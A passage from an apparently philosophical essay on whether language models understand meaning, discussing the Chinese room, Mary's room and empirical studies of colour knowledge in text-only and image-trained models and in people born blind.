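Some patchworks fail badly outside familiar cases. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it learned to give valid routes nearly every time. But the street map implied by its directions included streets that couldn't physically exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%, whereas a driver who knew the real map could have found detours.

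In 2025 the same group trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The law that best fitted its force predictions was nonsense, and it varied between samples of solar systems.

Neither network was a general language model, and both were far smaller than the leading ones. But they show that accurate prediction is poor evidence of an accurate model of the world, even where such a model would make prediction easy, so each claim about internal structure needs its own experiment.

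Language models can also make mistakes about things people don't usually write down. In a standard test of whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". According to Keller and Eisenmann, the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. In 2025 other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model apparently could reason about beliefs but lacked an obvious fact about seeing. This is partly what Bender and Koller would expect from a system that has never seen anything, but the prompt could supply the missing fact in words.

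### Does the structure amount to understanding?

The philosopher Emma Borg argues in *LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms* (2025) that the debate is stuck between the Turing test and the Chinese room. One side points to good answers, and the other replies that good answers can be meaningless. She suggests asking what the sceptics think meaning requires. A common requirement is a firm link between words and things outside language.

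People who credit language models with understanding tend to think that the right internal structure links words closely enough to what they stand for. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* proposes that understanding means processing information with structures that function like those a human brain uses to understand. It points out that language models place words in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". A word's position can reflect properties of the thing it stands for, such as how fast and how dangerous a tiger is. On this view, Searle's claim that computers have syntax but no semantics may have been true of programs in 1980 but is not true of language models.

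The obvious objection is that such a space only relates words to other words. The man in the room could have a chart that placed Chinese characters with similar meanings close together and still not know which ones were about footwear. Nonzero accepts that Searle could say this, but answers that many models can now identify an apple through a phone's camera. But Searle had already considered a camera in his answer to the robot reply, where he said its signals would just be more symbols to the man.

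*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) offers a more careful defence. A metro map represents the stations partly because the arrangement of its dots matches the way the lines connect them, so matching structure might be a way to represent the world without causal contact. That would weaken the octopus story, which is most persuasive if causal contact is the only way. A match alone is not enough, since almost anything matches something. The system also has to use the match, and the match has to explain why the system succeeds. An intervention tests roughly this. But text-only models succeed at predicting text, so someone could still object that the structure in Llama 2 represents how people write about Paris and Rome, and not the cities themselves.

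Sceptics say that structure without grounding is still only syntax. Bender and Koller anticipated that researchers would find meaning-like patterns inside networks, and called similarity between words only a weak reflection of meaning. They also point out that children don't learn a language from television or radio. Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes, for example, didn't learn German. This is good evidence about children, but it can't show that no learner could learn a language that way, and language models read far more than any child hears.

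Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to prove that reading could never be enough for understanding. He describes a language as a set of concepts *K*, a set of words *W*, and a map *L* from each concept to its word. People's use of words produces a table *P* of the probability of each word in each context. A human speaker learns all of these, but a language model is given *W* and learns only *P*.

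A community of intelligent ants might share none of our concepts but have as many as we do, and therefore as many words. Their words might look the same as ours, since the look of a word is arbitrary, and their table *P* might be nearly the same too. A model trained on our texts would then be identical to one trained on theirs, and nothing in it would show whether a word stood for our concept or the ants'. Nissani calls this an ambiguity barrier and concludes that the model's words are detached from any meaning.

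He supports each step by saying that the coincidence is possible, however unlikely. But coincidences that are possible separately may not be possible together. If the ants' texts matched ours, they would contain "three plus five equals eight" and millions of other correct sums, and it is hard to see how those words could be about anything except numbers or something with the same structure. Guerzhoy's questions for students suggest other clues the octopus might use, such as recognising a constant like π in the messages or noticing that some words become common when the tide changes. Nissani's argument is much more convincing for "coconut" than for "three", which may be why arithmetic was the first of Bender and Koller's predictions to fail.

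*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) recasts the octopus as a statistician who has vectors for images as well as for the islanders' words. It suggests that if the two sets of vectors have similar arrangements, the octopus can work out how to convert one into the other, and could produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. This conflicts with another of Bender and Koller's predictions, that a model given text and photographs, with nothing to connect them, could not answer questions about the photographs. The argument doesn't extend to a text-only model, because this octopus has seen pictures of other things.

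Nissani also says that current language models evidently contain no set of concepts. His proof that human brains do is that some of their cells respond to one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, whether the stimulus is a picture or a name. By that standard, the concept neurons in Keller and Eisenmann's survey and the Texas activity in Claude are at least some evidence that language models have concepts too. He could drop this claim and keep the ambiguity argument, since the ants' model would contain the same neurons.

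Sahlgren and Carlsson think both sides are wrong to treat understanding as a single thing. Someone may understand the word "door" well enough to use it in a sentence, to point at a door, or to open one for a person who calls out "door!" while carrying a heavy box. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, and each comes in degrees. A text-only model can't point at a door or open one, but it can use the word in a sentence. They call this structural understanding and see no reason to deny that it is real. They also note that defining understanding as recognising what a speaker intends has an odd consequence. A simple scripted program that books restaurant tables by sorting each reply into a few possible intentions would understand language better than a model that does nearly as well as people at reading comprehension.

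Their view fits the experimental results best, because the results are so uneven that a single yes or no would hide the differences. The Othello network tracks the board almost perfectly, but through a jumble of local rules. The taxi network gives good directions but fails when streets are closed. Searle, who held that computers understand nothing, would not accept this view as a compromise, and a list of abilities doesn't show that he was wrong.

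### Whether thought needs senses

Much of the sceptics' case depends on the assumption that a system without senses can't think about anything. David Chalmers examined this assumption in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), the published version of his 2023 lecture to the American Philosophical Association. As he sets out the argument, language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the premise that thought requires senses, which he states more exactly as the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at some time could sense at that time or earlier.

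A single possible exception would refute that claim, so Chalmers looks for a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense or form mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has working senses that he isn't using. Chalmers prefers an imaginary AI system with no inputs, which judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

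Such a system is easy to conceive, and Chalmers argues that we should accept it as possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. He considers several possible reasons. One is the view, held by some psychologists, that every human concept is built from sensory material. This is much less plausible for "two" than for "red", and even if it were true of people, it wouldn't rule out other kinds of mind. Another is the view, held by some philosophers, that what we think depends on our surroundings. Hilary Putnam made a good case for this about thoughts of water, but it doesn't follow that thoughts about two plus two also depend on our surroundings.

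An opponent might say that real thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, so the imagined system does something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that a machine that schminked would be in most ways on a par with a person who thinks.

His argument is persuasive for arithmetic but less so for subjects closer to experience. He accepts that a being without senses would be limited in what it could think about. He claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove they can't think, not that they do. Searle could agree with all of this, because he objected to the idea that running a program is enough for thought, and a thinker without senses might think for some other reason.

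### What the evidence can reach in Searle's argument

Of the premises in Searle's argument, the evidence bears most directly on the claim that programs are purely syntactic. Suppose the man in the room works through the Othello network by hand. He fills sheets of paper with numbers, and a researcher with a trained probe can read the position of every disc from them. If she secretly changes some of the numbers so that they encode a different board, his next move will be legal on that board. He doesn't know that he is playing a game. He is handling symbols by their form, but a good explanation of why his moves are legal also has to mention the board.

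Searle could reply that the board exists only in the mind of the researcher with the probe. That would be fair if the probe were the only evidence, but it is a weaker answer to the intervention, because the network's moves depended on the probed patterns before anyone looked for them.

The evidence doesn't settle whether Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics is true. The intervention shows that some numbers in the network correspond to a board and that others depend on them, but Searle never denied that a computer's states could correspond to things or cause one another. In his 1980 paper he ridiculed the suggestion that thermostats have beliefs, although a thermostat's state corresponds to the room's temperature and controls the heating. People who agree with him about thermostats will regard the Othello network as a more complicated thermostat, however accurate the probe,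 while those who think that a correspondence is about something once a system uses it will regard the network as a counterexample to his premise.

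## Mary's room: what a model learns about colour from text alone

Chalmers's case for thought without senses is weakest for subjects close to experience, such as colour. But people can put a lot of what they know about colour into words, and Mary, in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, has learned all of that and more without seeing any colour.

### Jackson's argument

Mary is a brilliant vision scientist who studies the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky and say "red" or "blue". She knows, for example, which wavelengths reach the eye and how the brain responds. Then she leaves the room, or someone gives her a colour television. Jackson thought she would obviously learn something new.

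Jackson's 1982 paper also describes Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps because he sees two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue, where everyone else sees one red. Jackson argued that we could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour is like, which puts the reader in Mary's position.

Some readers thought Jackson's point was that Mary couldn't imagine red. He replied in 1986 that her imagination didn't matter, because the argument is about what she knows. When she leaves, she finds out something about other people, namely what they have been experiencing all along. His argument then goes roughly like this:

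1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. She doesn't know every fact about them, because she learns one when she first sees red.
3. Therefore, some facts about people are not physical facts.

If the argument works, physicalism is false. Most physicalists who reply to it dispute the second premise or the step from it to the conclusion.

### How far a language model resembles Mary

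A text-only model is trained on physics textbooks, paint catalogues and love poems, but it has never seen a colour. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, compare such models to Mary. Their version of Jackson's argument concludes that some knowledge depends on the senses. This is much weaker than Jackson's conclusion, and a physicalist could accept it.

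The comparison with Mary is loose. Jackson stipulates that she knows every physical fact, whereas a model has only what people happened to write, which leaves out a lot and gets some of it wrong. If a model doesn't know something about colour, that may just be because nobody wrote it down. Mary also has working eyes, so she has seen black, white and grey, and she sees red when she leaves the room. A text-only model has no visual input, and it may not experience anything at all.

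Experiments on text-only models can therefore show how much Mary could have learned from an ordinary library, but not whether she learns something when she is released.

### Comparing two tables of colours

Researchers can't show colours to a model that takes only text, so they mostly test whether it has learned how colours are related. Orange is more like red than like green, for instance, and someone could know this without having seen any of the three. People judge how alike each pair of colours is, and a table of their judgements gives the similarity structure of those colours. Researchers can make the same kind of table for a model by measuring how alike its vectors for the colour words are.

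Suppose that people and a model produce the following similarities for four colours. (These numbers are made up to show the method.)

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Blue and green | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Orange and green | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Red and green | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Red and blue | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Orange and blue | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The model's numbers are all high, so it makes sense to compare only the order of the pairs. With six pairs, there are 15 ways to ask which of two pairs is more alike. The model gives the same answer as people to 12 of these questions and a different answer to three, because it puts red too close to green and blue. A real model might make this mistake because people often write about these colours together, for example when they discuss traffic lights or political parties. A common measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is

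τ = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ number of comparisons

which here is (12 − 3) ÷ 15, or 0.6. Two tables in exactly the same order would score 1, and unrelated tables would score about 0.

### Eighteen colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this comparison for 18 common English colour words. They started from a survey in which 51 people had each named 330 colour chips. They placed each word at the average position of the chips that people had given that name, in a space called CIELAB. The space has one dimension for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow, and colours that are further apart in it look more different to people. They converted the distance *d* between two colours into a similarity:

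similarity = exp(−0.001 × *d*²)

Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and colours 30 units apart 0.41. At 100 units the similarity is practically zero, so moving two very different colours even further apart barely changes it.

For the other table, they put each colour word into hundreds of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the vectors that a language model produced. One of their models was BERT, which Google released in 2018. In BERT's table, as in the human one, violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender, pink and orange, while aqua, olive, black and grey were among the furthest away. (Orange is a surprising neighbour for violet, but it was in both lists.)

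Over all 18 words, BERT's highest τ with these sentences was 0.24. This is too high to be a coincidence, but it means BERT and the human table agreed on only about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The agreement came from broad groups of similar colours, and BERT did not reliably order the colours within a group correctly.

Abdou and colleagues got stronger results by training a linear probe to predict a colour chip's position in the CIELAB colour space. They scored the probe by the share of variation it explained, minus the share that the same kind of probe explained after they shuffled the colours.

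| Source of the word vectors | Best τ | Best probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of neighbouring words | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The probe scores are less informative than they look. Each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the words people used to name it, so it already contained information about how those people saw the chip. Even arbitrary word vectors might have done fairly well, which could explain why simple counts nearly matched BERT. The τ scores, which don't have this problem, are much lower.

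The models did better on warm colours than on cool ones. They did worse on colour words that often occur in set phrases, which makes sense because these phrases can be misleading (white wine, for example, is yellow).

BERT and ELECTRA are tiny by current standards, and later models can answer questions about colours directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours are. The ratings were close enough to people's to reproduce the colour wheel, in which the hues run from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

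### Rotten meat red

Words like "red" and "violet" are easy cases. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro, 2023) used 953,522 descriptions from a website where people make up names for colours, such as "mustard taxi yellow" and "mysterious skyscape". The study tested BERT and two similar models, and used software to rate how subjective each name was.

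The match between the models' vectors and the actual colours was weak, and it got weaker as the names became more subjective. Loyola and colleagues suggest that a model may need grounding to understand such names. But they didn't test how well people could match the names to the colours. If you asked ten people to pick out the colour called "mysterious skyscape", they would probably pick ten different colours. The models may have failed partly because the names contain little information about the colours.

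The same models were surprisingly good at comparing colours. Loyola and colleagues gave them pairs of colour names and asked for the missing word in sentences like "Rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper", where the right answer was "darker". Given about ten examples, the models usually ranked the right word at or near the top of their guesses, even for very subjective names. Some of this may have been luck, because a model could do reasonably well by always guessing common words like "darker" and "lighter". Knowing that rotten meat is darker than a ripe pepper is also easier than knowing the exact colour of either.

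### From carrots to justice

People associate colours with abstract ideas as well as with objects. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, tested whether GPT-4 makes the same associations. The study first appeared in 2024, and the journal version of June 2026 added more experiments. They used ratings from 720 students, who each said how strongly they associated each of 71 coloured squares with five concepts from a set of 70, which included "carrot", "sleeping", "justice" and "beside".

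GPT-4 received each colour as a hex code, which web designers use to specify colours. The code #FF0000, for instance, means as much red as the screen can show, with no green or blue. Web pages contain huge numbers of these codes alongside ordinary text, so a model can learn which codes go with which words. Mary could similarly use a table of wavelengths to learn which ones go with which colour words.

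The average correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the students' was 0.71. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten GPT-4 responses for each rating. The correlation between two halves of the student group was 0.93, so GPT-4's ratings matched the students' well, but clearly not as well as another group of students' would.

GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. It did well on "lion", "peach" and "love", and badly on "bird", "shoes" and "greed". It did well when people linked a concept strongly to a few colours, as they do with love, and badly when they spread their ratings over many colours, as they do with birds. The students also agreed less with one another about concepts with widely spread ratings. Abstract concepts were not a problem in themselves, as the good result for "love" shows.

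However, GPT-4 may not be a fair stand-in for Mary. The version in this experiment took only text, but OpenAI designed GPT-4 to handle images too and did not publish the details of its training. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a text-only version of Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, and its average correlation with the students was only 0.39. That is a cleaner test of what a model can learn from text, but the model was probably too small to show how much a large text-only model could learn.

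### People who have never seen colour

People born blind are more like Mary than any language model is, because they have human minds and bodies and learn about colour almost entirely from what other people say. Locke thought they couldn't really understand colour. He described a studious blind man who announced that he finally knew what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

*Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, by Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues, is an early summary of work that appeared in full in 2021. They asked 20 people born blind, and about as many sighted people, what colour various objects are and how likely two objects of the same kind are to share a colour. The blind participants were less likely to know the colours of particular objects, perhaps because people rarely mention that bananas are yellow. But they were just as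 good at judging that two bananas probably have the same colour and two cars may well not, and they could explain why.

The blind participants made the same kind of inference about objects the researchers had invented, so they can't have been repeating facts they had heard. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, says they were applying a general theory of how colour works, which they almost certainly got from language. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that people since Locke have expected blind people to learn that tomatoes are "red" without understanding colour in any depth. These results are good evidence against that.

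Blind people also share some of sighted people's less obvious associations with colour. Many think of red as hot and blue as cold, as Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan note in *Learning about color from language* (2025). The same researchers had looked for the source of this knowledge in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (2021). They took word vectors that a network had learned from text, drew a line from "cold" to "hot", and measured where each colour word fell along it. These positions helped to predict both blind and sighted people's answers, so the association is present in ordinary language.

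*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who went blind early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Language may therefore not convey such associations at full strength.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) compared 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4. They asked the people how many colours certain objects are likely to have. The objects came in pairs of roughly the same shape, such as a fairy tale book, which is colourful because children like colours, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need to be.

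Blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with the average answers of a group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for sighted people outside that group. Both blind and sighted people gave higher numbers to objects that are more useful if they are colourful, and the blind participants often explained their answers by what the maker would have wanted.

GPT-4 also gave higher numbers to those objects, but its answers had a correlation of only about 0.50 with each person's. Hauptman and colleagues take this as a sign that it didn't fully match human performance. They may be right, but the comparison is biased against GPT-4, which supplied only one set of answers. Averaging the answers of 40 people removes most of their individual quirks, so almost anyone's answers will match that average better than they match a single set.

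On the differences within each pair of objects, GPT-4 agreed quite well with the blind participants (a correlation of 0.60) but not significantly with the sighted ones (0.23). With only 30 pairs, this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if GPT-4 and blind people rely on language while sighted people also remember what things look like.

### What colour is mathematics?

People can associate colours with things that have none. In *Statistical or embodied*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-3.5 about the colours of numbers, emotions, school subjects and made-up words. They wanted to know whether the statistics of language are enough to explain such associations, or whether people also draw on what they have seen and felt.

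*Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) describes a study of more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men, in which the researchers also put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times. Participants chose from a dozen colours, so two random choices would match about 8% of the time. For a typical word, 20% to 40% of the men chose the same colour. They most often chose blue for "math" and grey for the made-up word "gricker".

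GPT-3.5 was also very consistent. It chose blue for "math" even more reliably than people did, but it nearly always chose green for "gricker". "Grey", "green" and "gricker" all start with "gr", so the spelling may have influenced both choices. Overall, colour-blind and colour-seeing men agreed with each other more than either group agreed with GPT-3.5.

Guilbeault argues that colour-blind people would have been closer to the model if they understood colour only through statistics. In an interview in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), he says they can also draw on their emotions, sounds, and the colours they do see. He compares this to people's strong tendency to match certain made-up words with spiky shapes and others with round ones.

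This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Colour-blind men are not much like Mary, because they can see some colours. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* explains that people with the most common kind confuse certain colours, such as red and brown, but still see others, so they share a lot of visual experience with other men. Asking one model the same question 100 times is also more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. Even among the men, most didn't give the most popular answer, so a single person might also look unusual compared with the group. A fairer test would compare many different models with many people, or measure how much a typical person's answers differ from the group's.

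GPT-3.5 had more trouble with other tasks. When the researchers asked for the opposite of the colour of "math", people most often chose pink, while the model chose purple, and many of its answers to such questions made little sense. People could also interpret new metaphors more easily than the model. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* gives the example "It was a very pink party". Painters were the most likely to explain such phrases by appealing to experience, which suggests that working with colour changes how people think about it.

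Explanations are weak evidence of experience. In Hauptman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 justified its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", although it had presumably never seen one. Nadler and colleagues tested a model from 2022. Its incoherent answers show that it hadn't learned to reason about unusual colour metaphors, but they don't show that a model can't learn this from text, and newer models may well do better.

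### The look and sound of words

Lee and Lim tried to find things that text-only models can't learn. They noticed that a chatbot could correctly describe the letter H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, then wrongly answer that its top half didn't mirror its bottom half. They suspected that models learn facts about letters without learning what letters look like, much as Mary knows facts about red.

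The H-Test has ten tasks. In each one, the model sees 50 examples sorted into two groups and must sort new examples without being told the rule. In one task, everything in group A ends with a punctuation mark, and in another, the words in group A rhyme. Other rules involve capital letters, repeated words and palindromes. The people who took the test got everything right.

Most text-only models did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 52% and the largest Llama 2 scored 45%. Claude 2 did best, with about 60%. Giving the models more examples made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step usually made them worse. GPT-3.5 didn't improve significantly even after Lee and Lim trained it on 1,000 examples of each task.

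GPT-4o scored 75% and Claude 3 Opus scored 76%. Image input alone doesn't explain their success, because LLaVA, an open model that also accepts images, scored only 55%. Lee and Lim say they don't know what made the difference.

These scores are from 2024, and there don't seem to be any published ones for the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably do much better, since they can spell a word out letter by letter or write a short program to test a possible rule.

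The older models may have failed because of how they process text, rather than because they lack senses. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it can't directly inspect how a word is spelled. When critics raised this online, Lee replied that GPT-4 also uses tokens and had scored nearly 80%. So tokens don't make the test impossible, but they could still make it much harder.

Most of the H-Test isn't about experience. A blind person can tell from Braille whether a sentence ends with a full stop, and a one-line program can check it without any senses. Rhyme is more closely tied to experience because it depends on sound, but a pronouncing dictionary is enough to work out which words rhyme. So the H-Test shows that some models lacked information about the form of words, which is different from lacking the experience of colour, as Mary does.

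### What Mary would score

Mary could take any of these tests before leaving her room and do extremely well, and seeing a tomato would not improve her scores. She knows that people find orange more like red than like green, and she can predict which squares they will associate with justice. She can even predict which colours most men who don't choose grey for "gricker" will choose instead, because all of this follows from physical facts about people's brains.

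A model's mistakes on these tests therefore correspond to gaps in Mary's library, which Jackson ruled out when he described the case, rather than to the gap in her knowledge. Some of those gaps in the library now look small. Text contains the broad similarities between colours, many of their associations, and enough about the purposes of colour for people born blind to reason about objects nobody has described to them. It seems to be a poorer source for the colours of particular things, the finer differences between similar shades, and associations that are weak even among people. Nobody has shown whether a large text-only model trained today would still fall short on these, or by how much.

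None of this challenges Jackson's second premise, and neither would a model that matched people on every question about colour. Jackson accepted that Mary could learn all the right answers in her black-and-white room, but he thought she still wouldn't know what it is like to see red, however much she read.

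## Mary's room: what changes when the model is given images

Jackson's argument depends on what happens when Mary leaves her black-and-white room. A text-only model goes through a similar change when engineers enable it to process images. Unlike anyone observing Mary, researchers can keep a copy of the earlier model and compare it with the new one.

### Joining an image encoder to a language model

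A language model can work on vectors that come from images as well as words. A separate network called an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a converter changes those into vectors the language model can use. The converted vectors go into the prompt alongside the text, as if they were words.

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) described a way to do this without altering the language model at all. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, kept the image encoder fixed as well and trained only the converter, which was a single linear map:

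**v** = *W***h** + **b**

Here **h** is a vector from the encoder, **v** is the vector that the language model receives, and training on captioned pictures sets the numbers in *W* and **b**. The language model was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained only on text. For one of the encoders, *W* contained about 12.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of GPT-J's parameter count.

It is surprising that such a simple converter works, because a linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten an arrangement of points but can't rearrange it freely. Suppose the step from a cat to a tiger in the encoder's space is the same as the step from a small dog to a wolf. A linear map keeps equal steps equal, so it can put all four animals in the right places only if the language model arranges them in much the same way.

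Merullo and colleagues tested this with about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the language model's caption named the right animal.

| Image encoder | What it had learned from | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | Pictures with category labels | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13% |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | Nothing | 0.4% |

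Neither BEIT nor the language model had been trained on images paired with text. With BEIT, the language model usually named the wrong animal, but its mistakes were about as close to the right animal as those it made with the other encoders. It might call a squirrel a rabbit, for instance. So a network trained only on text and one trained only on images seem to represent the world in roughly similar ways, at least for broad properties like size and habitat. Finer distinctions probably depend on language, because people give different names to animals that look alike, while training on images alone does little to separate them.

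Most current systems have a more complicated converter and a language model trained further on questions about pictures. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) found that in Gemma, a Google model of this kind, the word and picture vectors for many concepts already match in the first layer, although nobody had trained the model to match them there.

### What the model brings from its reading

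GPT-J could answer some questions about photographs without seeing them. After four worked examples, it got 37% right with no picture and 40% right when it received the picture through CLIP. People tend to ask about ordinary scenes, so a model trained on a lot of text can guess many of the answers.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 controlled experiments to find the source of this advantage. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, gave them the same training with images, and tested them on questions about pictures. Models trained on more code, mathematics and science did better at visual reasoning, such as counting objects or working out how they were arranged. Performance kept improving until these subjects made up about three-quarters of the text. A little text describing how things look was important,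 but adding more soon stopped helping.

Skills closer to perception, such as reading small print in a picture, depended more on the image encoder and on training with images. One might expect roughly the same of Mary, who would leave her room already able to reason about what she saw but might need practice at telling scarlet from crimson. The effects were small. In one search over mixtures of text, the models' average accuracy on pictures ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%.

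### Models with and without images

None of this shows whether training on images improves what a model knows about how people see. In the study that produced the colour-wheel result, Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate similarities within six kinds of sensation, including colour. The two older models were trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images. If the images helped GPT-4 with vision in particular, its lead over the older models should have been largest for colour.

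| Sensation | Best model's correlation with people | GPT-4's lead over the older models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Colour | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | None |
| Consonants | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Taste | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | None |

GPT-4 improved as much on pitch and taste as on colour, though it had never heard or tasted anything. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that it had simply learned from richer text. But they gave it the colours as hex codes, so they didn't test it on colours it could see.

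A much larger comparison seems to point the other way. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 English words on 18 features, for which they already had ratings from people. Some features had no direct link to the senses, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad. Others were about how much people experience a thing through senses such as sight and smell, or by moving part of the body. The table shows how closely the models' ratings correlated with people's for some of these features.

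| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Exciting or calm | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Concrete or abstract | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, added two Google models, the text-only PaLM and the image-trained Gemini. They also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses, but in only 4 of 24 on sensory features and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and movement features.

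To test whether images were responsible, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlates with sight in people's ratings. Ease of imagining correlates strongly with sight, and taste hardly at all. The strength of this correlation explained about 70% of the variation across features in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. In the earlier version of the study, the pattern for GPT-4 was weaker when they replaced sight with another feature.

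That is what we would see if images had helped with visual features in particular, but Xu and colleagues admit that they can't isolate the effect of images, because the companies published so little about how they trained these models. One of their own results also counts against the explanation, since DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, matched people about as well as GPT-4 did. GPT-3.5 may also have scored 0.26 for ease of imagining because it misunderstood the question, as it did far better on concreteness, which people rate in a similar way.

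Mary could answer these questions before her release, just as she could the colour tests given to text-only models. When Xu and colleagues asked how much the models experienced things through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience them.

### The same scene in code and in a picture

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, made a cleaner comparison between two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, and a version of each that was further trained with images. The task was to count rectangles and trapeziums. A model received either a picture of the shapes or a short program that draws them line by line, in random order. The program contains everything needed to make the picture, but it is hard to tell what it draws without visualising it or doing some geometry.

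The image-trained models did far better with the picture than with the program, where they did about as badly as the text-only versions. Probes of their internal activity also found no more information about the shapes than in the text-only versions, so training on images had not taught them to visualize what they read.

Singh and colleagues then trained a smaller Qwen model to produce, from the program alone, the internal activity it would have had on seeing the picture. Its counting improved, even though they hadn't told it that it would have to count anything. The improvement extended to scenes with eight shapes, although the model had trained on scenes with at most four. So the network could learn the missing skill, but ordinary image training had failed to teach it. This is one artificial task and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the newest models may not have the same weakness.

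### An ability, a meeting or a new concept

Most physicalists accept that Mary gains something when she sees the tomato, but they deny that she learns a non-physical fact. David Lewis (1988) and Laurence Nemirow (1990) argued that she gains the ability to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability, rather than another fact, when they learn to ride one.

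On this view, a model given images should acquire skills it couldn't get from text. The captioning results fit well, because a system that couldn't take in pictures before can now say what is in them. The shape-counting results fit less well, because Lewis's abilities occur together in most people, but the image-trained models could recognise shapes in a picture without becoming any better at visualising them from a description. Perhaps this is only a difference between models and people. But a related objection to the view is that people can also have the knowledge without the abilities. Someone looking at a paint chart knows what a particular shade looks like, even if a minute later she can't imagine it or pick it out from its neighbours.

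Terence Horgan (1984) and Brian Loar (1990) argued instead that Mary acquires a new concept and uses it to think about a fact she already knew. Suppose a man knows all morning that his meeting starts at noon, then looks up and realises that it starts *now*. He has learned something that makes him get up, but there is no extra fact about when the meeting starts.

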